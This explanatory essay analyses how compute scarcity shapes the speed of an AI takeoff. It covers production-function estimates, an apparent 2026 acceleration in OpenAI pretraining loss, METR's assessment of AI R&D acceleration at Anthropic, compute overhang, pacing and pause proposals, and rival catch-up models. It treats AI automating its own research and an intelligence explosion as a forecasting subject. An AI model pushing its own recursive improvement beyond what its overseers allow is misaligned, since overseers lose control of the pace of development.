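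Forethought mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI workers replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows there is no absolute limit in the formula's sense, but it wouldn't help the first system's owners, because their AI workers also run on chips and would need far more compute to imitate an experiment than to run it.

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and it says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, so a year's work would take eleven days. If ρ is −0.2, progress is 10 times as fast and the same work would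 take five weeks.

### Seven times faster since February

By 2026 AI was doing a large share of the work inside leading labs, so researchers could start looking for signs of a bottleneck in practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reviewed what was known by September (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Forethought's Tom Davidson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They calculated that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, but only if no other bottleneck emerged.

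They called the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu had to guess.

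Two months later, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, and METR fitted a trend to the data, leaving out an internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss could suddenly start falling faster because AI researchers had begun finding better training methods, or because training compute had suddenly increased.

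OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The production function supports that account. Assuming that loss tracked the pace of research, a sevenfold acceleration with the same experiment compute would have required about 50 times as much labour with ρ = 0, or about 190 times with ρ = −0.2. No reported benefit from AI in early 2026 comes close to that increase.

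In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) gives a detailed explanation that doesn't depend on AI labour. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its human researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its backlog of ideas and the chips it had accumulated in the meantime in several larger training runs close together.

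OpenAI's loss had been stuck at about 0.90. By the power law from 2020, cutting it to 0.76 takes about five doublings of training compute, or a factor of 30. Training compute across the industry had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so two years of missed growth, plus a few months of the current year's, would supply that increase. This is only a rough check. Knowing how much compute each model used would settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published those figures. If the estimate is roughly right, larger training runs could explain most of the drop without any help from AI researchers.

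The slow years before 2026 also exaggerate the contrast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Those stages rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

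The omission hides much of OpenAI's progress before 2026. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index that combines scores on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index.

Some of the acceleration may not be real. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. That could affect comparisons with the oldest models, but the change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

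On this evidence, AI labour was probably a minor cause of the sevenfold acceleration. Accumulated human research and a return to larger training runs explain more of it, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

### AI labour at Anthropic

The case for AI labour is stronger at Anthropic, which METR investigated for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Kaplan's figures also support this, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

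Training compute isn't the same as experiment compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. He uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

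This is the production function with ρ = 0 and slightly unequal weights. If R&D compute had stayed fixed, labour would have had to grow 3.2-fold to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If both had grown together, each would have needed to grow only 1.9-fold. After accounting for the growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. By the same formula, a second machine would speed up progress by 46% if it doubled labour and by 37% if it doubled R&D compute.

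Anthropic may also have adopted a better method later than OpenAI did. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before they answer. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's scores show one similar change of slope, about a year later, which could be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning.

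In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, 12 times the labour and 1.9 times the progress would mean a severe bottleneck, with ρ at about −0.9. The simpler explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The twelvefold figure applies only to people using the newest model, whereas the change in pace covers a whole year. People may also overestimate their own gains. METR (2026) notes that earlier reports of two- and fourfold improvements came with strong warnings about how to interpret them.

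METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even the full analysis might not have revealed much about the limits the first system would face. With fixed experiment compute, four times the labour makes progress 2.0 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both. But a thousand times the labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 4.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4.

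## How scarce compute affects takeoff speed

The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much hardware already exists when the first system's software is ready. Compute overhang is existing hardware that could at once run many copies of the system or a larger version of it. Its size is the ratio:

C / R

C is the compute the owners could give the system within days, and R is the compute it needs to do one skilled researcher's work. There is no overhang if C/R is 1, but if it is a million, the owners start with the equivalent of a million skilled researchers.

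In debates about pausing AI, the phrase often also means the chips that would pile up while governments banned large training runs, and that would let a company train a much bigger model as soon as the ban ended. In devrandom's essay, it meant the hardware capacity left over after training, which exists even if the software arrived on time. "Capability overhang" refers to abilities of existing models that nobody has yet put to use, rather than to spare hardware.

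With a parallel exponent of 0.5, a system that arrives with a million researcher-equivalents does research about 32 times as fast as one that arrives with a thousand (1,000^0.5), so it does a year of the smaller system's work in less than two weeks. A thousandfold increase in hardware takes ten doublings, so if hardware doubled every two years, the software would have to arrive twenty years late to create that overhang. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, a delay of about seven years would be enough.

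### Why an early takeoff might be gentler

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford asked what would follow if software turned out to be harder than hardware. They started from an argument, made by Moravec and others, that cheap computers would match the brain's computing power within a few decades, that the software would probably follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

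The argument is weakest where it assumes that cheap hardware leads to working software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suggests that progress depends on rare insights and slow experiments, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

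Their own argument has three premises:

1. An AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, which can make it faster, cleverer or more numerous. More effective intelligence means a faster takeoff.
2. If the first system is hardware-limited, meaning that enough compute was the last thing to arrive, it will run on roughly the largest machine its makers can afford. They will have little room for extra copies, and takeoff will go only as fast as new hardware arrives.
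3. If the first system is software-limited, meaning that the right program was the last thing to arrive, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime. The owners can run many copies at once, and takeoff can be sudden.

Someone who thinks AI software is fairly easy to develop should expect an early takeoff that at first keeps pace with Moore's law, while someone who thinks it is hard should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg finds it difficult to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

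### Testing the premises

The argument doesn't require effective intelligence to be proportional to hardware, but it does require λ to be reasonably large. That is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's explanation of why software is slow. If extra people hardly speed up research because it waits for rare insights, extra copies of an AI may not speed it up much either. At λ = 0.1, a thousand times as many researchers only double the pace. A pessimist about software can therefore expect a late but fairly smooth takeoff. The main reply is that AI researchers could also think faster, which would speed up a series of insights even when extra workers don't, though the experiments between insights would still take time.

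The premise about hardware-limited arrival fits a hand-written program better than a trained model. Today, compute would most likely delay the first system because *training* requires so much of it. By the earlier arithmetic, the cluster that trained the system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the first day. The system would therefore arrive with an enormous overhang even though hardware had delayed it, unless it needed thousands of copies to do one person's job.

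A more general objection is that better software soon creates an overhang. Suppose the first system has only enough compute to do the work of a thousand researchers. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can do the work of ten thousand. At the current rate of improvement, 2.5 times a year, a tenfold gain takes two and a half years, though AI researchers might achieve it sooner.

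This objection shows that a hardware-limited takeoff need not stay slow, but starting with less hardware is still an advantage because it lengthens the whole process, even when software improvements eventually make up for the shortage. By the growth equation, a thousand researcher-equivalents would need 32 months to complete an improvement that a million would complete in one, including the time spent finding the savings.

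AI has developed more gradually than the premise of software-limited arrival assumes, in which the last insight turns a useless program into a capable one. Companies already use their chips to run weaker models, some of which do research. If those models supplied the equivalent of 500,000 researchers the day before the first system arrived, replacing them with a system worth a million would only double the total. The existing chips might also run a new kind of software poorly, because their designers optimised them for present-day neural networks. A late breakthrough could still cause a sharp takeoff, but only if the new system were much better than the models already running and could use the same hardware.

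### When easier AI means a faster takeoff

Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about early arrival. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that going from the first to the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run.

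Without help from AI, developers might at first increase that compute about fivefold a year, partly by using a larger share of the world's chips. Once they could no longer raise that share, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year, and crossing the whole gap would take around eight years. With AI speeding up research and investment, the median simulation crosses the gap in 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5.

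If AI is easier to develop than expected, less progress remains to be made. The largest training run will also use a smaller share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can expand it quickly by outbidding other users. The cluster in the earlier worked example amounts to about 17,000 H100s, while the world's stock should reach about 40 million by the end of 2026. If a cluster of that size could train the first system, developers could bid for a world stock over 2,000 times as large. If training took a quarter of the world's chips, they could expand the run only fourfold before they had to wait for new ones.

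Sandberg assumes that the first project already uses nearly all the hardware it can afford, whereas Davidson allows for a project that has barely started spending. An early takeoff is slower only if the first system's owners are already close to the limit of what they can buy, rent or take from other uses.

### How quickly scarcity can ease

Owners can get more compute fastest by moving their own chips from other work. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report, says that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with only 27% going to serve paying users. The rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. Turning away every paying customer would give that other work just 37% more compute (27/73), well short of doubling it. With λ = 0.5, this would speed up research by at most 17%.

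Buying hardware takes longer and requires money. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI with no special skill in hardware should do whatever it does best, perhaps writing software, and trade for better machines. This seems right for the first system, but its owners would depend on the existing chip industry and on people willing to finance them. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, on revenue of $35 billion. AI companies and their suppliers have issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, and borrowing is getting more expensive for the weaker ones. Over three months, the extra interest investors require from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by more than five percentage points.

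EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) cites tighter financing, slower revenue growth at AI companies and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres as reasons for the cut. At the average power the world's AI chips used per H100-equivalent in January, 5.8 gigawatts would run more than 8 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the stock expected at the end of 2026. A first system that clearly worked would make investors much more willing to pay, but the delayed data centres would still take time to finish.

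AI could also improve the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which better AI leads to better AI, and gives rough odds that each loop, once automated, would make progress accelerate by itself. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
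| Better software | about three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Better chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% |
| More chip factories | years to build them | 80% |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because its returns diminish least. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, as long as there are enough raw materials, whereas software researchers use up their easiest ideas. Returns have also been high in chip technology, where each doubling of research effort has yielded about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. A shortage of chips could therefore produce a takeoff that begins at the pace of recent years and becomes extremely fast only after AI has transformed the factories.

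If software improves quickly, new chips may arrive too late to matter much. If AI researchers cut the doubling time of software efficiency from nine months to one, while the world's hardware still doubled every nine months, owners would gain only about 8% more hardware with each doubling of efficiency, compared with the 41% they needed to keep progress exponential in the earlier example of growth on purchased hardware.

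### Building AI early or slowing the chips

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that building advanced AI sooner would probably make takeoff slower because the compute overhang would be smaller. Within a year, newspapers reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics saw a contradiction, because if scarce chips make takeoff safer, adding trillions of dollars' worth of them removes that protection.

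Supporters of building early can answer that a fast but steady expansion is less dangerous than a sudden jump. If every new chip is immediately used to run slightly better models, developers see problems as they appear and society has time to react. The worst case would be for cheap hardware to accumulate in homes, cars and offices for decades before a program appeared that could suddenly use all of it.

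That answer is a reason not to wait while chip factories keep expanding, but not a reason to expand them faster. A delay creates an overhang only if hardware grows during it, so if everyone stopped work on both chips and software for twenty years, takeoff would be no faster when they resumed. Early AI also attracts investment in chips, as the debt figures for 2026 show, so starting sooner can shorten the period of scarcity that was supposed to slow takeoff. Starting early is most likely to slow takeoff if the chips ordered in response arrive only after most of the takeoff is over.

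In 2010, Sandberg thought that if the software seemed likely to come late, people might want to slow Moore's law deliberately, but he doubted that anyone would. He also considered speeding up brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer), which he expected to be limited by hardware. But if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle, emulation could also arrive late, with the same overhang.

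Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a recent proposal for a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models but could still make chips that only run approved ones. Some of these would have a model's weights built into the circuit. Governments would gradually phase out the older training chips. When the pause ended, companies would have plenty of hardware for running the old models but no large stock for training a new one. The proposal depends on governments agreeing to impose controls and on the few suppliers of chip-making equipment accepting them.

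### Pacing by compute

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to work out ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed. It offers several methods, including a temporary pause, a limit on each company's monthly risk, and minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.

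Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models these rules with a company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed it uses half of its compute to make AI more capable and 5% for safety research. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed of progress, and better AI speeds it up further. Takeoff, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all mental work, then lasts 18 months. If the company had m times as much research compute at every date, the length in months would be:

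T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√m)

The table shows what this formula implies for several changes, along with a case in which compute stops growing.

| Change | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| A second, equal set of hardware from the start, growing at the same rate | 14.4 months |
| A one-year pause in research, with compute still growing | 11.2 months after the pause |
| A tenth of the research compute throughout | 33 months |
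| No growth in compute after the start | 32 months |

The second set of machines saves only 20% of the time here, compared with 29% in the growth equation with fixed hardware. Compute is already doubling every six months, so the company without the second set is never far behind.

After a 12-month pause, the company has four times as much compute, so it goes through takeoff in 11.2 months if it returns to its old division of resources. Because of this overhang, the pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months and makes the period of rapid change shorter than it would have been.

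Gan proposes limiting how much of the new compute goes to capability research. A company that starts a year late can follow the original 18-month path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees three-eighths for safety research or customers. In the version that puts all the spare compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. These percentages are much less certain than the compute arithmetic, because the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan uses as an input, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

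In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour moving resources out of the riskiest research if pacing becomes necessary, although they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. Any such rule needs inspectors who can tell what the chips are being used for. Counting chips isn't enough, because the same ones can train a more capable model or test its safety.

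### If a rival owns the second machine

If a rival owns the second set of machines, instead of the first system's owners, the effect on the speed of progress depends on how far ideas spread between them. If two equal companies share nothing, the best AI in the world improves no faster than it would with one company, because both make the same discoveries separately. If they share everything and avoid repeating each other's work, they act like one company with twice the hardware and progress 1.41 times as fast (at λ = 0.5). Real competitors would fall in between, since researchers change jobs and companies publish or steal ideas.

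The second machine also reduces the time that the leader could afford to stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap every month. If the gap in ability is G when the leader halts, and the follower's own research speed stays constant, the follower catches up after:

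(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

A follower learns fastest from the leader when the gap between them is wide. As it gets closer, it has less to copy and must depend on its own research. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up.

A follower with as much compute as the leader is much harder to stay ahead of. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, even without any of the leader's ideas. It needs less than six months because compute has kept growing since the leader made the same progress.

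Growing compute also makes an agreement in which both sides stop harder to keep. The visible gap stays the same, but a secret project would have more hardware each month. In the main scenario, the time to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Gan finds that after about 19 months, or 11 if compute doubled every three months, monitoring would become too expensive for the two countries to keep the agreement. The 19- and 11-month figures depend on made-up values for what each country stands to gain, but the time to catch up shrinks because compute grows.

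The gap between the United States and China suggests how far ahead a hardware advantage can put one side. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. By itself, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close about half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves them six or seven months behind.

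Sixteen times the hardware is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each accounts for a little over three months. Doubling China's hardware would then reduce the 13-month advantage to about ten months, and giving China as much hardware as America has would remove it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably limit its companies' compute without losing the lead, because even a large cut would set them back only a few months and Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas to copy. But the estimate of how much they copy is based on little evidence, and the conclusion would be weaker if China obtained many more chips.

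### The November 2026 forecast

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that takeoff was probably close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

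The main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Extending the recent trend in a straight line puts the arrival of the AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027, though adding an estimate for May pushes this later.

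In the August version of their forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) estimate how much effective compute a company needs before AI can replace its software engineers. Compute affects the forecast mainly through this measure, which rises with more chips or better software. Once AI can replace the engineers, most further progress in the forecast comes from better software.

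 AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* likewise expected rapid progress to come mainly from using compute more efficiently, with extra training compute playing a smaller part.

Leading companies already buy nearly all the advanced AI hardware they can get, so a system that arrived in 2027 would be limited more by hardware than by software. Sandberg would then expect a gentle early takeoff, with progress starting at about the pace of new hardware. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts that software will improve faster than hardware, which is plausible if λ/β is above 1 and experiments don't run short.

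The 1.7-fold figure is the weakest part of the case because Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

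The assumption that nobody slows down may also fail. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. If Anthropic's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a six-week delay would give it about 19% more compute when training began.
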